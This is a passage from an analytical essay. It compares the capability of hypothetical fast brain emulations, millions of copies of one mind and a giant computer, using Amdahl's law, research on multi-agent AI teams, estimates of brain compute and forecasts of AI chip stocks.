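Restarting an emulation from a rested copy cures tiredness but erases whatever it has worked out since the copy was saved. For long problems, the examiner has to let one copy continue and watch for decline. Vinge worried that a fast mind would burn out, and Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible as they gain experience, so that younger copies eventually take over their work. Nobody knows when this would happen, because no human mind has lasted much beyond 120 years. Fast Emulation would let an examiner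 investigate this quickly, since it reaches one subjective year in just under nine hours, ten in less than four days and 100 in about five weeks. The examiner could repeat the test at each of these points and compare the scores with those of a fresh copy.

### Who would be copied

Emulations might also score high because of who was copied. Hanson argues that employers would have little reason to use an average mind. Once an outstanding worker has been scanned, employers can make as many copies as they can afford to run, and each copy needs about as much computing power as a copy of anyone else. He therefore expects most emulations to descend from fewer than about a thousand exceptionally productive people.

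By a rough calculation, if employers chose the best 1,000 of 8.2 billion people to emulate, all of them would be more than five standard deviations above average in whatever quality the employers wanted. If that quality were IQ, they would all score above about 177. But employers would also want people who work hard and get on with others, including copies of themselves. If employers chose people for productivity, and productivity correlated with IQ at 0.5, the average IQ of the chosen thousand would be about 140. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 124.

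Hanson's argument is persuasive for a mature industry with many scans to choose from. The first emulations might be much less impressive, because destructive scanning would limit the choice to people who had died or were willing to die. Many of them would be old or ill, and their fluid intelligence could be well below its peak.

If people are chosen for copying because of their ability, comparing their emulations with the average person would mix the effect of selection with the effect of emulation. A copy of a Nobel prize-winner may outscore most people at normal speed simply because the prize-winner did. Comparing the emulation with the original expert avoids this problem, and so does comparing it with humanity's best individual, since the humans compared include the people chosen for copying.

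### How far emulation has got

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain of any species well enough to carry out this procedure. When Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features, no model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of these neurons in a virtual body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Another model, trained on recordings from 284 worms, can predict the worm's neural activity for only about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting it accurately for about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

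Even in this simple animal, up to half of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 map combined several worms, so a model based on it might reach level 4 but couldn't emulate one particular worm.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two main ways to validate a model of an animal's brain. Researchers can compare its neural activity with recordings they didn't use to build it, or connect it to a virtual body and see whether it behaves like the animal. They also recommend disturbing the model, for example by switching off particular neurons, and checking how it responds.

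Behaviour alone is an unreliable test of an emulation. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment that connected a model of a worm's nervous system to the virtual body of a fly. A separate neural network learned to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the skill of walking must have come from the trained network rather than the model of the worm's nervous system.

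The same problem affects the virtual fly from Eon Systems, which the company's chief executive seemed to describe as an upload. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objects that the brain model only switched on the body's ready-made programs for walking and grooming. Even random signals could make such a body appear to behave. The foundation wants to judge a model by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, rather than by whether it finds the food. It also asks whether an upload carries over an individual's memories, which is roughly the difference between levels 4 and 5.

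Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used stricter controls. They turned the map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into an untrained model of 172,433 simplified neurons. Before running any tests, they chose 15 neural pathways whose effects biologists already know and wrote down what would count as a pass. The model passed on seven of the 15 pathways.

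They then put the model in a virtual body and let it search for sources of an odour among obstacles.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Brain connected as in the map | 95% |
| Same number of connections per neuron, but to shuffled partners | 18% |
| Leg movements replayed from earlier runs, with the senses disconnected | 2% |

The shuffled brain is the most useful control because it had the same body and the same rules for using it. Its failure shows that the real pattern of connections contributed to the result. But the experiment doesn't show that the model can steer, because the researchers wrote the rule for turning towards a smell by hand, and the brain mainly supplied a signal for how attractive the smell was.

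To test learning, the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal that weakened certain connections. All 20 flies stopped approaching the odour, but they also stopped when the signal came without it, because about two-thirds of the neurons that should have identified the smell were firing all the time. The flies did not learn from the pairing itself until the researchers reduced one class of connection to 15% of its strength. A human emulation with a similar fault might hold a normal conversation and still be unable to learn from a book.

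Other researchers have started to compare a moving virtual fly with living ones. At a neuroscience conference in November, a team from the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented a model that links the fly's motor neurons to its 96 leg muscles, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their nerves. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), when the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, activity in the neurons that run from its brain to its nerve cord was similar to that in real flies making such movements. This is closer to the kind of evidence the Carboncopies Foundation wants, though only for one kind of behaviour.

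Hobbyists have connected fly brain maps to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations didn't show a brain model turning what it sensed into suitable movements. The one that played Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had been tuned to a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault also notes that a map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these or fit them to data.

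By Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, the best fly models are probably around level 3. They produce several kinds of fly-like activity, but nothing close to the full range of a fly's behaviour and learning. Researchers have traced the individual connections in almost none of the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the largest piece anyone had traced was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contained some 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully checked 104. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation with a scientist among the report's contributors, thinks a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

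## How much capability extra speed and extra copies buy

Million Copies produces 1,000 times as many total hours of thought as Fast Emulation. But some thoughts can't begin until earlier ones finish, and extra copies can't shorten that wait.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much extra processors can speed up a job, and his argument applies equally to copies of a mind. Suppose a job takes one expert a time T, and a share s of it is serial work, whose steps must follow one another. N copies can divide up the rest, so they need

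time = sT + (1 − s)T/N

Dividing T by this gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If a fifth of the work is serial, no number of copies can finish more than five times as fast as one. Sixteen copies are four times as fast, and a million are just under five times as fast. The formula also overstates the speed-up because it leaves out the time the copies spend communicating.

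A faster mind has no such limit. If it thinks k times as fast, it does every step, serial or not, in 1/k of the time and finishes the job in T/k.

The serial share depends partly on how people arrange the work. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg gives the example of summing 1,024 numbers. One person needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 people, each can add one pair, which leaves 512 numbers. The next round leaves 256, and so on until one number is left after ten rounds, so the team is about 100 times as fast. Nobody can split up the calculation of the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity this way, because each position depends on the ones just before it.

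### A one-year project

Most projects also involve waiting for something in the outside world, such as a cell culture that takes a week to grow, and neither extra speed nor extra copies shorten the wait. Suppose an expert's project takes a year, of which 10% is waiting for experiments and 90% is thinking, and a fifth of the thinking has to be done in sequence.

| | One expert | Fast Emulation | Million Copies |
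|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 36.5 days | 36.5 days | 36.5 days |
| Serial thought | 65.7 days | 1.6 hours | 65.7 days |
| Thought that copies can share | 262.8 days | 6.3 hours | 23 seconds |
| Total | 365 days | about 37 days | about 102 days |

Without any waiting, a year of pure thought would take Fast Emulation about 9 hours and Million Copies 73 days. A little waiting therefore cuts Fast Emulation's speed-up from 1,000 to just under 10, but reduces Million Copies' speed-up only from 5 to 3.6.

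The order changes if very little of the thought is serial:

| Serial share of the thought | Fast Emulation, 10% waiting | Million Copies, 10% waiting | Fast Emulation, no waiting | Million Copies, no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.8 days | 200.8 days | 8.8 hours | 182.5 days |
| 20% | 36.8 days | 102.2 days | 8.8 hours | 73 days |
| 1% | 36.8 days | 39.8 days | 8.8 hours | 3.7 days |
| 0.1% | 36.8 days | 36.8 days | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
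| None | 36.8 days | 36.5 days | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |

Fast Emulation and Million Copies tie when about one part in 1,000 of the thought is serial, because Fast Emulation is 1,000 times as fast. If less of it is serial, Million Copies finishes first, though with 10% waiting its lead is never more than eight hours. Waiting adds the same number of days to both, so it never changes which finishes first, but it can make the gap small compared with the total time. If 90% of the project were waiting and a fifth of the thought were serial, Fast Emulation would take 329 days and Million Copies 336.

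For Fast Emulation, the 36.5 days of waiting amount to 100 subjective years, while the thinking takes less than one subjective year. It could use some of that waiting time to plan each experiment more carefully or to get more out of old data, and might then need fewer experiments. The formula leaves out this possibility because it holds the waiting time fixed.

### Whether one fast mind can replace a crowd

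In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group of minds can do, at least as well, because it can do the group's pieces of work one after another and never has to explain anything to a colleague. Amdahl's formula supports this argument. If a task takes one mind time T, a mind N times as fast takes T/N, and N copies working together take longer than that unless none of the work is serial.

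Extra speed and extra copies should be compared at similar levels of computing power. Fast Emulation uses about 1,000 brains' worth, so it should be compared with a thousand copies, which would take just over 73 days to do the year of pure thought. Million Copies should be compared with a mind running a million times as fast, which would take 32 seconds.

Grace considers the counterexample that people in a group often have different knowledge and approaches, so together they can do much more productive thinking than one person could. She replies that a single fast system could also use varied approaches at different times.

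Her reply works better for approaches than for knowledge. A mathematician can try algebra in the morning and geometry in the afternoon, but learning medicine would take years. If a profession takes ten years to learn, Fast Emulation could learn 100 of them in a calendar year, if its memory and patience held out. Million Copies could eventually contain a million different specialists, but training them would take ten years. Fast Emulation would also be limited to what it could learn from books and simulations. It couldn't train as a surgeon in four days, because its patients would still heal at the normal rate.

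The counterexample therefore applies little to Million Copies at the start, when every copy knows the same things, and much more to the human race, which already has surgeons, chemists and translators.

Memory is another exception, and Grace doesn't discuss it. A thousand copies have a thousand brains' worth of memory, while Fast Emulation has only one. If they were working on a very large design, each copy could keep a different part in mind, but Fast Emulation would have to write most of it down and keep rereading its notes. The two are equal only in computing power, though Fast Emulation's speed may well make up for its smaller memory.

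### How much of science is serial

The shares in the one-year project are made up. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the serial share of real research is large. He thinks the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because of a long chain of discoveries that depended on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He calls the length of such a chain "serial causal depth".

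The chip maker Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it hadn't made yet. This evidence is suggestive, but Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Brains are especially limited in serial depth. A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so a person's brain can do at most about 100 steps in a row in that time, however many billions of neurons it uses. Fast Emulation can do about 100,000 such steps in a second of clock time, while Million Copies can still do only about 100.

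The share of research time spent waiting varies between fields. Yudkowsky puts mathematics at one extreme, because almost nothing but thought limits it, and astronomy and high-energy physics at the other, because they depend on expensive instruments. Doubling the speed of all astronomers, he says, would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". His rough test for the fields in between is whether a laboratory closes at night. If the instruments were the bottleneck, nobody would leave them idle while the researchers slept. Most laboratories do close, so he concludes that thinking is usually the scarcer resource.

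The test is clever, but it only describes laboratories that run at human speed. The expert spends 90% of the one-year project thinking, while Fast Emulation spends about 99% of its time on the same project waiting. At that speed, instruments limit even a mostly theoretical project. Yudkowsky expects a fast mind to respond by building faster instruments, and accepts that building them would take time.

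### What more researchers have bought

Yudkowsky also believes that human science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra people. His impression is that science made no more real progress from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, even though there were far more scientists in the later period. He says he knows most fields only from a distance.

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that the effective number of researchers in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not sped up. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

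These figures don't show what would happen if 18 times as many people worked on the same problem, because the problems changed as well. A reader who commented on Grace's notes gave an example from research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, required little more than making some graphene, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking two sheets of graphene with an insulating layer between them, wiring up the stack and then destroying the surface it rested on.

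If research productivity is falling because problems are getting harder, that would hold back both Fast Emulation and Million Copies, whereas too many people working on the same things would hold back only Million Copies. We can't tell from Bloom's figures which explanation is right. Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people run science, including bureaucracy and the need to train each researcher from scratch. A million copies of an expert wouldn't each need that training, at least in the expert's own field.

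### What more thinking time buys

Chess gives the clearest measure of how much extra thinking time improves performance. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling a program's thinking time adds about 50 to 70 rating points, with smaller gains as programs get stronger. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, which would add 500 to 700 points. Under the Elo formula, that lead corresponds to odds of between 18 and 56 to one in favour of the faster program.

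If this applied to people, a strong club player rated 2,000 would play at a level between 2,500 and 2,700 when sped up 1,000 times, which is grandmaster strength but below the world champion's. The estimate is probably too high, because a program uses extra time to search more moves and forgets nothing, while a person loses track of long variations and keeps coming back to the same few ideas. Fast Emulation would have 50 subjective hours for each three-minute move, and nobody has much practice at thinking about one move for that long.

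Some games limit how well anyone can play. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a player who never loses can't improve by thinking faster. More time also doesn't give a mind ideas it is unable to have, as Vinge's example of the dog suggests.

Some newer evidence comes from reasoning models, AI models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, and after training, the models think both better and for longer. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) separated these effects on three benchmarks and found that longer thinking accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total improvement.

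This shows that extra thinking time can greatly help a mind that knows how to use it. Ord notes that the models could think for longer because of their training. An emulated expert starts with a person's habits, which suit problems that take from minutes to a few decades. The exact percentages surely don't transfer to emulations, but emulations would probably also need to learn how to use the extra time.

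### What more agents buy

Teams of AI agents are the closest existing thing to Million Copies, because they often consist of many instances of one model. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) used such teams to test Amdahl's law in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave teams of one to five identical agents a coding job with 20 parts and varied how many of the parts depended on one another.

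When 18 of the 20 parts were independent, teams were typically about 2.2 times as fast as one agent. The maximum under Amdahl's formula is 1.8 times for two agents and 3.6 times for five. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to that limit, but teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short. When 16 parts depended on one another, extra agents brought almost no gain. The parts were assigned in advance, so the agents didn't even have to decide who would do what.

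*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of results from single agents and four kinds of team in 260 set-ups. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step constrains the next. Mistakes also spread more when agents worked separately than when a coordinator checked their work.

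The losses at planning shouldn't transfer to emulations. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total amount of computation as the single agent, so each team member had less computation to use. Each of the Million Copies has a whole brain. If dividing up a plan made it worse, they could leave the planning to one copy and do as well as the expert, though they would then gain nothing from the other 999,999.

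Another way to use copies is to ask them all the same question and take a vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tried this with 13 models and teams of up to 30 agents. On questions where one correct agent is enough in principle, the chance that at least one agent was right rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as the teams grew, but voting captured almost none of this gain. Letting agents revise their answers after seeing those of others helped considerably, though seeing one other agent's answer helped nearly as much as seeing 29.

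A vote among near-identical minds can't correct a mistake that most of them make. Suppose that an expert, asked a hard question on many different days, would give the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among a million copies of the expert would almost certainly choose the wrong answer, even though about 400,000 of them were right. If a program can check the answers, as with a formal proof, one correct copy is enough, so having many copies helps enormously. If nobody can check them, the vote only shows which answer the expert was most likely to give.

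Averaging estimates has a similar limit. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and finds that adding agents can run into a hard ceiling. A standard statistical formula shows how. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging N of their judgements is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

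independent judgements. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten. Copies of one expert, who share all their training and blind spots, might well have a higher correlation than that.

Copies can speed up even serial work a little by racing each other. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), five teams of agents worked on the same task in parallel and stopped as soon as one had an answer. This was 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as one team and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. A million copies could race in the same way, and the winner would be whichever copy happened to try a short route first. Amdahl's formula leaves out this gain because it assumes every copy takes the same route.

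Bigger teams can also do worse. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that teams of one to seven agents with a shared memory improved with experience, and that larger teams usually did better. But a team of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task, perhaps because the larger team had to put more effort into communication.

The most useful exchange rate comes from a later analysis by Ord, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 475*. Ord counted tokens, the pieces of text a model produces as it thinks. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to do as well as one agent. Each of the four therefore produced about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the swarm could finish in half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents improved results as much as giving one agent three to five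 times as many tokens.

A million is 10⁶, so if Ord's rate held all the way up, Million Copies would be worth one mind doing between 3⁶ and 5⁶ times as much thinking, or roughly 700 to 16,000 times. Fast Emulation does 1,000 times as much, which is inside that range. At the four-agent swarm's rate, where four times the agents were worth twice the thinking, a million copies would be worth exactly 1,000 times the thinking, the same as Fast Emulation.

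This is a huge extrapolation. Most of these experiments used 30 agents or fewer, and even the swarm that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematics problem in 2026 had only about 10,000 (Davenport 2026, *It's the Agents, Stupid!*). The estimate also covers only tasks where more thinking of any kind improves the result. Amdahl's limit still applies to Million Copies on a project with a long chain of steps that must be done in order.

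AI agents may become better at working together. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to organise groups of agents as carefully as they would build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he writes that he now thinks he was wrong, because the agents have learned to organise the work themselves. An expert's copies would start with whatever skill at teamwork the expert had.

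Emulations would have an advantage over human teams because they could copy one member's state of mind into others. Yudkowsky points out that none of the people who played chess against Kasparov as "the World" could do this after analysing a position. Million Copies could replace 100 members with copies of the one who understood the position. But the team would lose whatever those 100 had worked out themselves, unless engineers learned to merge two brains. After each round of work, the team would have to choose between copying one member's understanding and passing on everybody's results in words.

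### Whose clock to use

Hutter imagines a society of emulations living in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the people and their world together, nobody inside notices any change unless they look out at the real world, where people would appear slower, "but not dumber". Conversations, experiments and arguments inside go exactly as they would have without the speedup, so even if the society ran a million times as fast, its members would not find themselves more intelligent.

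Fast Emulation, by contrast, has sped up while the world it deals with has not. Hutter notes that this has the same effect as slowing the world down. The mind can think more about each thing it observes, so its decisions should be better reasoned, but it observes less in each subjective hour and receives less than nine hours of news in a subjective year.

The choice of clock can therefore reverse a ranking. Fast Emulation finishes the one-year project in 37 days by the outside clock and beats the expert. The project takes it about 101 years by its own clock, nearly all of it waiting, so the expert wins on that measure. The two tie on a year of pure thought if each is timed by its own clock.

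Sandberg's account of why speed is valuable helps to decide which clock to use. Speed produces more results in a given period and can get something done before another event happens. A weather forecast is useless once the weather has arrived. Japan's earthquake warning system is valuable because it can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. In some financial markets, being slightly faster than competitors can bring in most of the profit. In all these cases outside events set the deadline, so the outside clock is the right one.

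Outside time is also the right clock for comparing a machine with the human race, because both have to act in the same world. As with the puzzle test, subjective time is better for measuring how well a mind thinks. Hutter asks whether one of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent because it is faster, and doesn't offer a firm answer. Using both clocks makes a single answer unnecessary, because the programs score the same in subjective time while the faster one scores higher in outside time.

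### Against one expert and the organised human race

Measured in outside time, neither emulation case needs to do worse than the expert whose mind it copies. Fast Emulation is faster at anything that involves thinking. Million Copies can always give the whole job to one copy, so it can at least match the expert, but on purely serial work it can do no better.

The organised human race is harder to beat. The test from Genewein and colleagues gives a machine about one year to beat ten years of work by a large group of experts. The table uses 30,000 experts and three invented jobs. It assumes that no time is lost to waiting or coordination and that everyone is equally able. The second column shows how long one expert would need working alone.

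| Job | Total thought | Longest serial chain | 30,000 experts | Fast Emulation | Million Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very long argument | 200 years | 150 years | 150 years | 73 days | 150 years |
| A large design | 50,000 years | 5 years | 6.7 years | 50 years | 5 years |
| A vast search | 500,000 years | 5 weeks | 16.8 years | 500 years | 7 months |

Fast Emulation passes the test on the long argument, which the human group couldn't finish in ten years or even a century. It does far worse than the group on the other two jobs. Million Copies passes on the vast search but is no faster than the human group on the long argument. Neither emulation case dominates the organised human race or is dominated by it.

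On the large design, Million Copies finishes about a quarter sooner than the human group, well short of ten times as fast. Even that small lead depends on the copies already knowing everything the design requires. An airliner needs specialists in engines, materials, electronics and many other subjects, and the human group can recruit them on the first day. If the copies had to spend four years learning those subjects, they would take nine years in total and finish more than two years after the human group.

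## Ranking by computing power

Giant Computer is still unranked because it is defined only by its computing power, which is 1,000 times that of the human race. To calculate that power, we first need an estimate of a single brain's computing power.

### How much computing one brain needs

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

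The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. A simple model needs about one arithmetic operation to work out the effect of each signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second (FLOP/s). He thinks this range probably covers learning too, though he is less sure of that.

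A second approach starts with software that can already do the job of one part of the brain, and scales up its computing needs to the whole brain. One image-recognition program uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the program 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses, in his middle case, that the program would need 100 times as much computing to match people fully, and that the task occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls the guesses behind this estimate "very made-up".

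| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from a simple account of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up from neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Comparing communication inside brains and supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit for ordinary computing on a brain's 20 watts | No more than about 7 × 10²¹ |

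Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do a brain's work, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required.

The human race's computing power, he explains, can only mean an amount that would probably be enough to do what all human brains do. He compares estimating it to planning a brick bridge with only an old steel one to study. Someone might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning the smallest number that would do, and it isn't clear what it would mean to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

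### The human race against the world's chips

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 8.2 billion people total 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which gives Giant Computer 8.2 × 10²⁷. Any error in the estimate for one brain applies to every brain, so it doesn't average out across billions of them. The total for the human race could therefore be anywhere from 8.2 × 10²² to 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, with a small chance that it is above 8.2 × 10³⁰.

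The research group Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia processor. Its *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by how many operations they can do each second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than those in most scientific computing. The marketed rating for the H100 in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out at about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. By Carlsmith's central figure, one H100 has about the computing power of two brains.

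In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that this kind of capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If it has kept growing at that rate, the stock in December 2026 is about 36 million H100-equivalents, or 7.1 × 10²² operations a second. That equals 71 million brains at the central figure, or just under 1% of the human race.

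| FLOP/s per brain | Human race's total | AI chips as a share of it, December 2026 | When the totals cross at 2.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10²² | 87% | Early 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% | Late 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.009% | 2036 |
| 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10³⁰ | About a hundred-millionth | 2046 |

Each tenfold change in the estimate for a brain moves the crossing by 2.4 years. Errors in the count of chips matter much less. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would move the crossing by five months, though in the first row that is enough for it to have happened already. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest sites hold 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's total. This implies a stock of 44 million in July, although the 12 million may include unfinished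 sites. Starting from 44 million would bring the central date forward by about eight months. Counting 16-bit operations instead would push it back by about nine months, because an H100 does half as many of them.

The growth rate is a bigger concern. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the central estimate for the crossing would move from 2031 to 2038. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, with weak signs of further slowing. The last row of the table is not very reliable because it assumes 20 years of growth at the present rate.

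The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast this crossing in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and the human race 10²⁶, and expected the computers built each year to provide at least 10²⁶ by the early 2030s. At today's growth rate, the stock of AI chips alone would pass 10²⁶ in 2034. His hardware forecast has held up fairly well. He expected machines to become more intelligent than humanity only in the 2040s, some years after they matched its computing power.

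### The Sentience Quotient

Another way to rank hardware is by how much it does for its weight. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article about alien minds, proposed a "Sentience Quotient" for any thinker in the universe:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

where I is the information a brain can process, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram.

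Freitas set the bottom of the scale by imagining the worst possible brain, a single neuron with the mass of the universe (10⁵² kg) that takes the age of the universe (10¹⁸ seconds) to process one bit. Its SQ is −70. For the top, he used the physicist Hans Bremermann's argument that quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to processing about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and, by Freitas's estimate, processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits a second, which gives people an SQ of +13.

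| Thinker | SQ |
|---|---|
| Worst possible brain | −70 |
| Venus flytrap | +1 |
| Apple II, a home computer of 1977 | +5 |
| Cray I, a supercomputer of 1976 | +9 |
| Human being | +13 |
| Computer made of superconducting switches | +23 |
| Bremermann's limit | +50 |

The scale has a true zero for processing and applies to any physical mind, but it measures efficiency, not total processing. Eight billion brains process eight billion times as much information as one brain but also weigh eight billion times as much, so the human race has the same SQ as one person, +13. Counting the weight of its libraries and factories too would lower its score.

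A small, fast chip can therefore outrank a civilisation. An H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. If its circuit board weighs 2 kg, its SQ is about +16, three points above the human race. Yet by Freitas's figures, all human brains together process some seven million times as much information as the board. A single superconducting switch, which can only switch, has an SQ of +23.

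The quotient also distinguishes poorly between brains. Honeybees score within a few points of people because their neurons are much like ours. Million Copies scores the same as one copy on the same kind of hardware, and so does Fast Emulation if its speed comes from using 1,000 times as many chips. The human score also depends on the method of calculation. In an earlier version, *Xenology* (Freitas 1979) divided by the mass of the whole body, allowed for neurons that duplicate each other's work, and got about +10, or a thousandth as much processing per kilogram.

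Freitas presented SQ as a limit on a mind's potential and conceded that a badly programmed brain with a high SQ "could still be very stupid", which may also be true of a Giant Computer.

### Why hardware does not rank minds

An H100's FLOP/s rating describes how much computation it could run, regardless of what it is running. An H100 that only adds one to a number repeatedly can perform as many operations a second as one that is proving a theorem.

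More computing power usually can't make up for bad software by letting a machine try every possibility, because the number of possibilities usually grows much faster than the machine's power. Suppose that Giant Computer writes out every possible text made of 26 letters and spaces, and needs only one operation for each text. In a year it could get through all the texts of 24 characters. A machine with the human race's computing power, a thousandth as much, could get through all the texts of 22 characters. Most short proofs are thousands of characters long. The same rapid growth is why approximating AIXI takes so much computation.

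Good software avoids most of this searching. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second in its 1997 victory. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with results at the level of the best human players. Ranking the two machines by search speed would have put the phone 10,000 times lower.

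AI software has also improved quickly. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, better methods make up for a thousandfold disadvantage in hardware in less than seven years. The price of running a model that reaches a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, the price falls a thousandfold in between one and just over three years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so these figures overstate the improvement in software.

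FLOP/s is unreliable even for comparing hardware. Li found that the operations per second of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The capacity measure includes memory and communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains, and newer chips have improved more in these than in arithmetic.

The best argument for taking raw power seriously is that a large enough machine can produce its own software. Carlsmith points out that training turns computing and data into programs that nobody would know how to write by hand. Training takes a lot of computation. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took a billion times as many to train. Giant Computer could easily do that much. Epoch AI estimates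 that training Grok 4, a large language model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Giant Computer could do in a sixteenth of a second.

Training still needs data and somebody who knows what to train. With neither, the machine might have to evolve intelligence from nothing. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating the evolution of animal brains would take around 10⁴¹ operations. Giant Computer would need about 390,000 years for that, although a well-planned search might be far quicker than natural selection. So its computing power is good evidence of what skilled owners could do with it. In Bostrom's terms, that power adds to the machine's indirect reach, but its direct reach is zero until somebody loads a program.

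### What emulation software would add

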